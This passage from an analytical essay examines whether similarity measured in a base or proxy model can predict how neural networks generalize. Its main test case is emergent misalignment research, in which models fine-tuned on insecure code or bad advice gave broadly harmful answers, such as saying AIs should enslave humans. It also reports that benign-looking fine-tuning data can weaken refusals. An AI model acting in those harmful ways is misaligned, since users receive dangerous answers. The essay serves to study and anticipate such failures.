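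### Calculating the learned kernel

It is sometimes possible to calculate where the kernel will end up without training the network. In the three-weight example, very small training steps keep u² − v₁² − v₂² at its initial value, which is 1. Fitting the two answers requires uv₁ = 1 and uv₂ = −1, so u²(v₁² + v₂²) = 2. Combining these facts gives

u² = 1 + 2/u².

This is a fixed-point equation, because the number we want appears on both sides. We can solve it by guessing a value, putting it into the right-hand side and repeating with the result. Starting from 1, this gives 3, 1.67, 2.2, 1.91, 2.05 and so on, approaching 2. Training would reach this same value, u² = 2, and we can calculate the final kernel from it.

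Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, derive much more complicated fixed-point equations for infinitely wide networks that learn features. The equations use the training answers, the dot products between inputs, and a few settings, such as the network's depth and how strongly it learns features. Solving them gives a kernel for each layer and a prediction for any new input. For squared error, the prediction is ordinary kernel regression with the learned kernel in place of the initial one.

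The calculation is possible because the hidden units in a layer become statistically independent as the layer's width approaches infinity. It starts with a guess at the kernels, which determines how a typical unit will respond to the training examples. Averaging over many such units gives new kernels, and these steps repeat until the kernels stop changing.

One version of the theory describes gradient descent with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero throughout training. By the end, weight decay has erased the influence of the random initial weights, leaving only what the training data sustain. It also supplies the constant c in the kernel regression formula. Lauditi and colleagues tested the formula on a network 5,000 units wide, trained on 300 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. With weight decay, the formula closely matched the network's answers to test images, but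 without it, the final kernel did not reproduce the network's answers.

A second version describes training with both weight decay and random noise. Its kernel is the dot product of the activations in the last hidden layer, which is very close to the similarity measure that supporters of the learned-similarity account use. But Lauditi and colleagues calculate those dot products from the training data instead of measuring them in a trained network.

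They compared both learned kernels with lazy ones at distinguishing aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The learned kernels had lower test error except in a narrow range of small training set sizes, where feature learning led to overfitting and the lazy kernel could do better. The predicted errors followed those of actual networks 5,000 units wide. For a convolutional network with two layers and about 1,000 units, the theory again matched the trained network closely, and the convolutional network did better than a fully connected one on large training sets.

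The evidence for deeper networks is less independent of the trained network. For a five-layer network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Lauditi and colleagues started their calculation from the trained network's own kernels, with random noise added. The calculation returned to nearly the same kernels. This supports the claim that the trained network satisfies the equations, but someone without the trained network might not have found that solution.

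The learned similarity depends on the training answers, as it does in the three-weight network. If A and B both have the answer +1, k(A, B) ends at +0.5 instead of −0.5. If we swap their original answers, the final kernel stays the same but the predictions for C and D change sign. Someone could therefore calculate the learned similarity, predict the answers to C and D, and then train the network to check. Like a length-scale chosen to fit the training data, this similarity is learned, but it isn't inferred from the behaviour it predicts.

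### The distance to language models

Lauditi and colleagues' equations cover fully connected and convolutional networks. Language models also use attention, which makes the representation of each word depend on other words in the text. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that extends the lazy kernel to attention, but a lazy kernel leaves out the changes in representation that make the problem hard.

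The calculation is also hard to scale, because it uses a table of similarities between all pairs of training examples for each layer. The table has a million entries per layer for a thousand images, and would have a billion billion for a billion passages of text. Lauditi and colleagues list the amount of computation needed to solve their equations as a problem for future work. Their theory also describes networks trained until their kernels settle, but developers often stop training a language model well before that.

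Some recent theories cover other kinds of network. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) covers networks with infinite depth as well as infinite width. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) extends the study of changing kernels to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. This brings the theory closer to models that process text, although today's leading language models mostly rely on attention.

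*A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) points out that existing theories can calculate how a kernel changes only within a particular limit, under an assumed form for the solution, or by tracking extra quantities. It proposes a statistical tendency that should hold without such a limit. This tendency narrows down how the kernel might change but doesn't give the similarity between two particular requests.

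Fine-tuning is an easier case, because it starts from a trained model whose representations researchers can measure directly.

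## Measuring similarity in a base model before fine-tuning

The main test case is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never gave harmful answers to these questions. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for teaching.

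*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers when the test format resembled the training format. They trained some models to continue lists of numbers, using answers full of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. These models gave the most harmful answers when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Models trained on insecure code gave more harmful answers when they had to write them as Python strings. Anyone can judge this resemblance from the prompts alone, independently of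 the model's behaviour, but this only works for differences as obvious as format.

### Distance from the training prompts

Li and colleagues looked for a more general measure in the base model's activations. They used six open models with 14 to 32 billion weights, and four datasets. One dataset was Betley's insecure code, and the other three were collections of bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports, respectively. They ran fine-tuning for 12 of the 24 possible pairings of model and dataset.

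For test prompts, they took 2,000 real user requests from Chatbot Arena, a public collection. They gave each request to a small model instructed to be evil and kept the 822 it answered harmfully. This removed many requests that leave little room for a harmful answer, such as an instruction to reply with a single letter.

Next, they ran each base model on its training prompts, recorded the activations at the last token (word or piece of a word) of each prompt, and averaged them to find the centre of the training data. The distance of a test prompt from the training data is then

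distance = 1 − cos(prompt, centre).

Suppose the centre of the medical data is (5, 1). A question about headaches at (4, 1) has a cosine distance of 0.001 from it, while a request to translate a sentence, at (1, 4), has a distance of 0.57. These distances predict that fine-tuning on bad medical advice will make the model's answer to the headache question more harmful than its translation.

After fine-tuning, each model answered all 822 prompts, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 0 (benign) to 100 (clearly evil). Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20 prompts, and averaged the scores in each bin. They then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between distance and harm across the bins, which is −1 if harm always falls as distance increases and 0 if there is no relationship. The correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 pairings, compared with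 −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

The second figure rules out the simple explanation that prompts near the training data get harmful answers from any model. The original models weren't uniformly harmless, since their scores could vary by more than 20 points, but this variation was almost unrelated to distance from the training data.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data while keeping its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into computer functions that returned the advice. The rewrites reduced misalignment in every model and dataset they tried, by 52.5 per cent on average. They attribute the reduction to format, because the test questions are more like requests for advice than requests for code. This is better evidence for the account than a correlation alone, because altering the similarity altered the behaviour.

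### Choosing the layer and the distance

For each pairing, Li and colleagues report the layer whose distances correlated best with the harm scores, which they could identify only after they had the scores. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of selection circular analysis, or "double dipping", because it uses the same data to choose what to measure and to test it.

Choosing the layer can't account for most of the −0.73 correlation. The 822 prompts make 42 bins, and if distance had nothing to do with harm in any layer, a Spearman correlation over 42 bins would typically differ from zero by about 0.16 by chance. The most negative correlation among 60 unrelated layers would be about −0.36 on average. Neighbouring layers in a real model are very similar, so the true figure would be closer to zero. The correlations at other layers also suggest that the choice of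 layer doesn't explain most of the result.

A developer with a new model still has to pick a layer. The paper offers little guidance, because its choice varies between analyses. When Google's Gemma is fine-tuned on insecure code, for example, the paper uses layer 39 in some analyses and layer 20 in another.

The choice of distance can matter even more. Using straight-line distance instead of cosine reverses the result for Gemma and insecure code, so that prompts further from the training data get more harmful answers. Li and colleagues trace this to the lengths of the activation vectors, which varied widely even though the vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99.

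Suppose the centre has length 60. Prompt P has length 85 and is 8 degrees from the centre, and prompt Q has length 60 and is 18 degrees from it. P has the higher cosine with the centre (0.99 against 0.95), but its straight-line distance is also greater (26.9 against 18.8) because P is so much longer. In Gemma, straight-line distance was almost entirely a measure of length, and longer vectors were associated with more harmful answers.

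Li and colleagues argue that the cosine recovers what the prompts mean. That is plausible, but they gave this explanation after seeing which measure worked. If they had committed to straight-line distance before fine-tuning, their prediction would have failed on Gemma, and a supporter of the account could have replied that they had measured the wrong similarity. The circularity charge can therefore apply to a measurement even when nobody used the fine-tuned model's behaviour to calculate it.

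### What the bins hide

Sorting prompts into bins by distance doesn't use the harm scores, so it isn't double dipping. The scores could influence the bins only if someone tried several bin sizes and kept the one that gave the best result. But averaging within bins makes any trend look tighter than it is.

Rusakov (2022) demonstrates this in *A misadventure of the correlation coefficient* with 300 simulated points scattered around a line with a slope of 0.5 between x = 0 and x = 1. The scatter has a standard deviation of 0.7, so we should expect a correlation of about 0.20 across the individual points. If we divide the points into ten bins and average each one, the expected correlation rises to about 0.75, although the line is no steeper.

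By the same arithmetic, averages of 20 prompts could give a correlation of −0.73 even if the correlation for single prompts were about −0.23. Distance would then account for about 5 per cent of the variation in harm between prompts. The real figure may be higher, since this calculation treats all the irregularity between bins as chance.

Averaging makes sense because the scores are noisy. Li and colleagues scored 200 of the answers by hand, and their scores correlated at only 0.60 with GPT-5.4's. Noise like this hides the relationship between distance and score on single prompts, even when that relationship is strong. The bins are a fair way to show that a trend exists, but they don't show how well distance would predict the answer to a single prompt, which a developer worried about a particular catastrophic request would need to know.

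### Open-ended prompts

A request for a poem allows many more answers than a request to translate a sentence, so a model that tends to produce harmful answers has more opportunity to do so with the poem. If open-ended prompts also lie near the training data, distance from that data will predict harm whether or not similarity contributes to it.

Li and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-5.4 rate how open-ended each prompt was. For the three advice datasets, which account for eight of the 12 pairings, the more open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data. If open-endedness were the only link between distance and harm, their correlation would be roughly the correlation between distance and open-endedness multiplied by the correlation between open-endedness and harm. Correlations of −0.85 and 0.85 would be enough to give −0.72.

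Comparing the models before and after fine-tuning doesn't remove this problem, because open-endedness makes little difference to how much harm a model does if it has no inclination to do harm. Choosing the best layer could make the problem worse. If some layers encode open-endedness more strongly than others, distances in those layers will correlate better with harm, so a researcher will pick those layers.

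The other four pairings are the strongest evidence for the account. Li and colleagues found no strong tendency for open-ended prompts to be nearer to insecure code. When they repeated the test for these four models on all 2,000 prompts, including those that leave little room for harm, the correlations were still between −0.64 and −0.86. Open-endedness is unlikely to explain these correlations. When they simply instructed the same base models to be evil, the average correlation was close to zero.

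Other properties of prompts, such as length, might still matter. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the standard test questions substantially changes how misaligned a model appears. Length is easy to measure, and a base model's activations could well reflect it.

### A test fixed in advance

A researcher could avoid most of these problems by writing down the whole procedure before fine-tuning. They would specify the distance measure, the token, the test prompts and the layer, perhaps as a fraction of the model's depth so that the procedure applies to models of any size. They would also state what result would count as a failure. For example, they could pair prompts of similar length and open-endedness, predict that the prompt nearer to the training data in each pair will get the more harmful answer, and agree to drop the similarity explanation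 if the prediction is right for fewer than 55 per cent of pairs.

The researcher should also report the correlation for single prompts and compare distance with simpler predictors, such as open-endedness alone. If distance predicts no better than the rule that open-ended prompts get worse answers, the model's representation isn't needed for the prediction.

Some of this requires no new fine-tuning. Li and colleagues have published their models and data, so someone could choose the layer using 11 of the pairings, test it on the twelfth, and repeat this for each pairing. The harm scores used to choose the layer would then be separate from the scores used to test it.

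### Small changes to a prompt

Li and colleagues' own follow-up experiment is a more serious problem for the account. They took eight of Betley's questions and made 200 versions of each by adding one or a few random tokens at the end. These additions barely change a question's meaning, yet the average harm score for a single question varied by 52 to 74 points across versions, depending on the model. They also made 100 paraphrases of each question.

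They then tried to predict which versions would get the most harmful answers, using three quantities. The first was distance from the training data. The second was a "misalignment direction", which other researchers had proposed as a general marker of emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues extracted it from each fine-tuned model's activations. The third was a direction in the base model's activations that they fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores. A successful prediction would give a correlation near −1 for distance and near +1 for the other two.

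| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Added tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, code | Added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, code | Added tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
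| Qwen3.5-27B, code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

Distance predicted almost nothing, even though the researchers again averaged the scores in bins. The changes were large enough to show up in the representation. By Li and colleagues' measure, versions of only eight questions covered between 31 and 64 per cent of the variance in the models' activations.

On this account, a fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on where a prompt lies relative to the training data. Here the prompts' positions and the model's behaviour both changed, but the sizes of the two changes were almost unrelated. Distance from the centre may therefore track something broader, such as the topic of a request or the kind of answer it calls for, which differs between prompts but not between versions of the same prompt. Li and colleagues leave open why distance seems to predict behaviour only when prompts differ in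 meaning.

One likely reason for the failure is that a single distance discards most of the information in an activation vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many different vectors make the same angle with the centre, and they may differ in the very features that later layers use.

### Is the fitted direction circular?

The fitted direction keeps some of that information. Let xᵢ be the base model's activation for prompt i, averaged over the tokens of its response, and let yᵢ be the harm score of the fine-tuned model's answer to the same prompt. With μ as the centre of the training data, Li and colleagues looked for the direction v that minimizes

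(1/n) Σ ((xᵢ − μ) · v − yᵢ)² + α|v|²,

where the sum runs over the 822 Chatbot Arena prompts. The predicted harm for a new prompt x is (x − μ) · v. This is kernel regression again, with the dot product as the kernel and the 822 scored prompts as the training examples.

The fit looks circular because it uses the kind of behaviour it is supposed to predict. An activation vector has several thousand numbers, so some direction would fit almost any set of 822 scores perfectly. If Li and colleagues had tested the direction on the same 822 prompts, a good fit would have been as uninformative as a 19-dimensional version of Shepard's map.

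But they tested it on versions of eight other questions, and the correlations could easily have been zero, as they nearly were for distance. The fit is therefore not circular, for the same reason that Meehl's Martian isn't when it sees seeds strengthen one response and predicts that they will strengthen another. Premise 5 of the charge, that the behaviour used as evidence is the behaviour predicted, is false here.

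The prediction still lacks much of what made distance attractive, because nobody can fit the direction until the fine-tuned model has answered hundreds of prompts. By then the developer has already decided to fine-tune, so the prediction is useful only for prompts too dangerous to try on the finished model.

The formula's prediction also isn't a measure of similarity to the training data. Apart from their effect on the harm scores, the training data enter the formula only through μ. The choice of μ somewhat affects which direction fits best, but once v is fixed, μ shifts every prediction by the same amount. A prompt exactly at the centre of the training data gets a predicted harm of 0, although on the distance account it should produce the most harm. The fitted direction shows that the base model's activations contain information about how the fine-tuned model will behave. A defender of the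 learned-similarity account must also claim that this information is about closeness to the training data.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) predicts a model's behaviour from its other behaviour rather than from its activations. It fine-tuned models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject area, then compared how often they did so inside and outside that area. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the two rates often fell along a straight line. This method isn't circular either, but like the fitted direction, it requires a model that has already been fine-tuned.

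### Predicting single questions

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also fitted a formula to outcomes, but they measured its accuracy on single questions instead of bins. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice or insecure code, then tested the fine-tuned models on either 320 questions about harm or 1,414 ordinary ones. Each model answered every question 50 or 100 times.

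For each question, Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the activations from before fine-tuning pointed along each of 150 random directions, and used these 150 numbers to predict the average harmlessness of the answers. They fitted the formula on some of the questions and tested it on the rest, where it explained between 22 and 52 per cent of the variation in the scores. When they shuffled the scores among the questions, it explained none.

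This result is hard to compare directly with Li and colleagues' −0.73, which gives a similar figure of 53 per cent when squared. Their figure describes averages of 20 prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues' describes individual questions, which are much harder to predict. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues averaged 50 or more answers per question, which removes a lot of the noise that remains in the single answers Li and colleagues scored.

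Zhang and colleagues' formula doesn't use the training data, so it could be capturing which questions tend to get worse answers from this model after almost any harmful fine-tuning. They point out that this can't fully explain the scores, because each question would then score nearly the same whichever dataset the model was fine-tuned on, and that didn't happen. But the formula can't show how much of its success comes from similarity to the financial advice or the insecure code.

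A second test in the same paper does compare the test questions with the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues found the 128 directions in which the training prompts varied most in the original model, and measured each test question's overlap with them, meaning how much of its activation lay along those directions. They predicted that fine-tuning would change the representations of questions with high overlap in much the same way as those of the training prompts. At the last token of each question in layer 32, overlap explained 84 per cent of the variation in how similar the changes were, compared with 3 per cent for overlap with random directions.

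That is strong support for part of the account, because the overlap is computed entirely from the model before fine-tuning and nobody fitted the directions to the changes. But the result depends heavily on where the overlap is measured. At layer 64, the model's last, overlap explained only 26 per cent, and averaging over all the tokens at layer 32 gave 25 per cent. Overlap also predicts changes in the representation, which are not the same as changes in the model's output.

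### What the training answers add

Li and colleagues calculate the centre from the training prompts, without the answers. Betley's secure and insecure coding examples are closely matched, so their centres should be almost the same, but only the insecure ones make a model broadly harmful. Distance from the prompts can at most predict where the effects of fine-tuning will be strongest. Predicting whether those effects will be harmful also requires looking at the answers.

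Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, do this with gradients, which show how far training on one example carries over to another, as in the neural tangent kernel. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples with those of harmful answers from models fine-tuned on insecure code. They then measured how often the insecure example in a random pair of one insecure and one secure example was more similar to the harmful answers. The rate expected by chance is 50%.

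| Model | Gradients before fine-tuning | Gradients after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.1% | 86.5% |

In the fine-tuned Mistral model, insecure code is similar to harmful answers about other subjects. Before fine-tuning, insecure code was slightly less similar to those answers than secure code was. A researcher who had calculated these similarities before fine-tuning would have had no reason to expect emergent misalignment.

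This is the best evidence for premise 3 of the circularity charge, because the relevant similarity seems not to have existed until fine-tuning created it, much as training changed the kernel of the network with three weights. But the evidence comes from only two models, and Reddy and colleagues used heavily compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of layers, so the base models might contain a connection that this method misses.

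Gradients from before fine-tuning were more useful for a simpler problem, which is that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless-looking data can also weaken a model's refusals. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20 per cent of a large dataset whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. This cut the success rate of one kind of attack on a small Qwen model from 47.7 to 37 per cent. They took the gradients from an even smaller model, so the result also involves using one model to predict another's behaviour.

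### Directions chosen by name

Another way to take account of the answers is to decide in advance which trait to look for. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As Li and colleagues describe the method, the direction for evil is the difference between a model's activations when it is instructed to be evil and its activations when it is instructed to be kind.

Suppose the average activation is (5, 4) for the evil instructions and (2, 0) for the kind ones. The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. The projection of any activation onto this vector is its dot product with the vector, divided by 5. A training answer at (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6 and one at (1, 0) has a projection of 0.6, so we predict that training on the first will make the model more evil than training on the second.

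This measurement is made before any fine-tuning and doesn't depend on the fine-tuned model's behaviour. It is also less flexible than distance, because the researcher has to name a trait and can't reinterpret the direction later.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight such directions to compare two sets of training texts that taught a model the same seven false facts in different ways. It ran both sets through the base model and projected the activations onto each direction. Only the direction for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) separated the two sets for all seven facts. The paper cautions that texts written differently might not show the same signal. It also notes that eight traits chosen in advance can't reveal a problem nobody anticipated, which is the most important case when screening real data. Emergent misalignment was such a problem, so a researcher choosing traits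 to check coding examples in 2024 might well have left out "evil".

Even after fixing the direction, a researcher still has to choose a layer. To find training examples that weaken a model's safety, *DataShield* (2026) measures how far their answers point along a direction for compliance. It compares several layers by using each one to select data, fine-tuning a model on those data, and counting how often attacks on the model succeed. This is a reasonable way to find a good layer, but it relies on the results of fine-tuning, so the chosen layer needs to be tested on other models or data.

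A direction that works for one dataset may be useless for another. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from several fine-tuned copies of Olmo, an open model. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, with an average cosine of −0.04.

The fine-tuning method also matters. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, whereas full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another team's experiment, in which low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code moved a model's activations along a persona direction, but full fine-tuning on the same data from the same starting weights did not. Distances and projections in the base model are the same in both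 cases, so they can't predict this difference. Like the constant c in kernel regression, the fine-tuning method is part of the inductive bias that similarity doesn't capture. Li and colleagues used only full fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues used only low-rank fine-tuning for their predictions.

### The base model is also a product of training

A critic could object that none of these measurements is independent, because the base model's representation places two prompts close together as a result of what the model learned earlier from text. The account would then explain one round of generalization by the results of an earlier one.

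There is evidence that fine-tuning draws on what a model learned in earlier training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona directions at various points during a model's pretraining. The directions formed early, and adding them to the finished chatbot's activations still brought out the corresponding traits.

To avoid circularity, a measurement only has to be independent of the behaviour it predicts, even if it depends on earlier training. Li and colleagues' distances depend on the base model and the training prompts, so anyone could have calculated all 822 of them before the fine-tuned model gave any answers. The distances also measure something other than the base model's own tendency to do harm, which was almost unrelated to them. Likewise, the sense of similarity that Quine attributes to animals can predict their responses even if natural selection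 shaped it.

The objection does show that the reply has limits. Measuring a base model can help predict what fine-tuning will do to it, but can't explain why the base model came to represent prompts as it does. Before a model's first round of training, there is no earlier version with a learned representation to measure, so a developer who wanted a prediction then would have to get it from a different model.

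## Measuring similarity in a smaller or a different model

A developer who wants a prediction before training a large model (the target) can first train a small one (the proxy) and apply the learned-similarity recipe to the proxy's activations.

Measuring similarity in a proxy model is the most direct way to deny premise 4 of the circularity charge, that the only evidence of a network's similarity measure is how the network generalizes. The target's answers can't affect the proxy's activations, so if the proxy places the Python request nearest to the frozen-program request and the target then refuses the Python request, the prediction has failed.

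A developer could still try ten proxies and report only the one that fits, so they have to choose the proxy, the layer and the distance measure in advance. A bigger worry is that the proxy and the model being explained may not represent the same inputs as similar.

### Small and large models trained on the same data

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether changes in training data affect small and large language models in the same way. They trained models of several sizes, from 40 million to 760 million weights, on each of ten datasets. Six of the datasets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and four came from methods that select useful text from a larger pool. They then measured every model's loss on six test sets: C4, the Pile, SQuAD, TriviaQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives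 to the correct text, so lower is better.

The larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so the computation grew roughly with the square of a model's size. A model with 57 million weights is about 13 times smaller than one with 760 million, but it took 175 times less computation to train. For each test set, Khaddaj and colleagues compared the ten losses of the small models with the ten losses of the large ones. Even at 57 million weights, the two sets of losses generally correlated strongly. For the smallest models, which took 370 times less computation than the large ones, the correlation stayed strong on four test sets but was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA.

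A proxy can be informative about a task it can't do. On HellaSwag and another test, COPA, some small models chose the right answer no more often than random guessing, yet their losses still rose and fell with those of the large models. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.15 after training on one dataset and 0.20 after training on another. If it prefers a wrong answer both times, its accuracy stays the same, but its loss falls from 1.90 to 1.61. That drop may be enough to show which dataset would help a larger model more.

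These correlations mostly concern average losses over whole test sets, but a developer worried about one dangerous request needs a prediction for that request. On single items, the small and large models' losses correlated well for the great majority of HellaSwag but less well for SQuAD. The ten datasets also differed greatly, which probably makes them easier to rank than two versions of the same dataset. The largest model had 760 million weights, the most that an academic budget allowed, so the experiment doesn't show how well a proxy would predict a model hundreds of times larger.

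In a more practical test, Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to choose training text for the 760-million-weight model. The model did better with the chosen text than with random text for every proxy, but the advantage began to shrink when training the proxy took only a quarter of the computation used to train the target. A proxy large enough to rank ten datasets may therefore be too small to choose individual passages.

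### Scoring single training examples

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested proxies on data attribution. Attribution methods score each training example by its effect on the model's answer to a test input. We add up the scores of a subset of the examples to predict the answer of a model trained on only that subset.

Suppose four training images have scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2 for a photograph of a cat. A model's total is the sum of the scores of its training images, and a higher total predicts more confidence in the right answer. The total is 4 for a model trained on the first two images, 3 for the first and third, 1 for the second and third, and −2 for the last two. We can check these predictions by training a model on each pair and ranking the four models by their actual confidence. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings,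 averaged over many test inputs. For this photograph, the correlation is 1 if the rankings match and 0.8 if the middle two models change places.

Researchers can estimate the scores by training models on many random subsets, but this may take tens of thousands of models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced a cheaper method. It treats a trained network as a linear function of its weights, much as the theory of lazy training does, but uses the gradients from the end of training. The score of training example i for a new input z is

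τᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

where φ(z) and φᵢ are randomly compressed gradients, Φ is the table of compressed gradients for all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to example i's correct answer. The score is a similarity between gradients with two corrections. The matrix inverse gives less credit to examples that resemble many others, as in kernel regression, and the last factor gives less credit to examples that the network already answers confidently. TRAK then averages over several networks trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero.

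Khaddaj and colleagues calculated TRAK scores in small image networks and used them to predict the outputs of the largest network in the study. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the small network was 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the small network was more than 1,000 times smaller.

The proxies therefore scored at least 90 per cent as high as the target model, but the target's own score was low. Using the target's own gradients gave a correlation of 0.21, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation in the rankings. Khaddaj and colleagues blame the low score on the limits of current attribution methods and the randomness of training, and they warn that proxy size might matter more with a better method.

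No method can remove the part of the error due to randomness. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the expected squared error of a prediction as

(prediction − average output)² + variance of the output,

where the average and variance are over repeated training runs on the same data. If half of the runs give a loss of 1 and half give a loss of 3, the best prediction is 2, and it is wrong by 1 every time.

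Ilyas and Engstrom make the variance zero by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. They then calculate exactly how a small change in each example's importance would affect the outcome of the whole training run. When they left out a random 1 per cent of the data, their predictions had an LDS of 0.96 for an image network and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model on which earlier methods did no better than guessing. The method isn't circular, because it uses one training run to predict others. But it needs the target's own training run, so it loses the main advantage of a proxy.

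### Influence is not similarity

Most of these results are about how training data affect a model's outputs, but the learned-similarity account works with a proxy only if the proxy and the target place the same inputs close together. Two models could both improve on trivia questions after training on Wikipedia and still differ in which questions they represent as similar.

Park and colleagues tested similarity between representations as an attribution method and found that it couldn't usefully predict how a network's outputs would change with its training data. In one experiment they trained a network to match photographs with captions, then measured how much the cosine between a photograph and its caption fell when they removed 400 training examples, less than 0.5 per cent of the total. Removing the 400 with the highest TRAK scores reduced the cosine by 0.36 on average, while removing the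 400 nearest neighbours in the network's own representation reduced it by only 0.11.

The results were similar for a language model that had learned facts from short passages. Removing the passages that TRAK picked cut its accuracy on those facts by 34 per cent, compared with only 12 per cent for removing the passages that stated the facts. This is possibly because models learn from the form of a sentence as well as its subject. A model might learn to call someone from Korea "Korean" partly from a passage that calls someone from Bulgaria "Bulgarian".

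This is evidence against a simple version of the account, in which the nearest examples have the most influence. But the recipe predicts only that the network will respond as it learned to respond to the nearest examples. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 almost identical requests about poisoning, all with refusals. Removing the 400 nearest to a new poisoning request would change very little, because the network would learn the same response from the other 600. The nearest examples would have almost no measurable influence, but the recipe would still correctly predict a refusal.

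### Do different models learn the same representation?

The most ambitious argument for proxies is that good models end up with much the same representation whatever their design. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main measure of agreement is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. If k is 10 and the models share seven neighbours, their agreement for that input is 0.7.

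Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks were more alike in which images they represented as similar. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar, when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one.

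Even if they are right, this may not help someone with a small proxy. A proxy is usually a weak model, and the weaker models agreed less with each other than the most capable ones did.

The evidence for convergence has also changed since 2024. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the width and depth of large models inflate some measures of agreement. Centred kernel alignment, which compares two models' whole tables of similarities, gives wide networks a positive score even when their representations are unrelated, unless there are many more inputs than dimensions. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which improves by chance when there are more pairs to compare. Choosing the layer where distance best predicts harm has the same problem.

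Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling one model's inputs, so that its representation of a dog might be matched with the other model's representation of a bridge, and repeating the whole search. They count only agreement above what the shuffled data typically produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. There was little to correct, because with 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, unrelated models share only about 1 per cent of their neighbours by chance.

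They conclude that models increasingly agree about which inputs are neighbours but not about how far apart they are. This agreement helps the simplest version of the learned-similarity recipe, which depends only on which training examples are nearest. It helps kernel regression less, because the exact similarities determine each example's weight.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement between models extends beyond small neighbourhoods to the overall structure of the inputs, even after correction, but weakens considerably when distances must match more closely. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers disagree because their criteria differ in strength. In their view, the original hypothesis is about the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it, shared neighbours, is near the weak end.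 A developer choosing a proxy should therefore check whether it agrees with models like the target on the specific comparison the prediction uses.

### Agreement and performance can come apart

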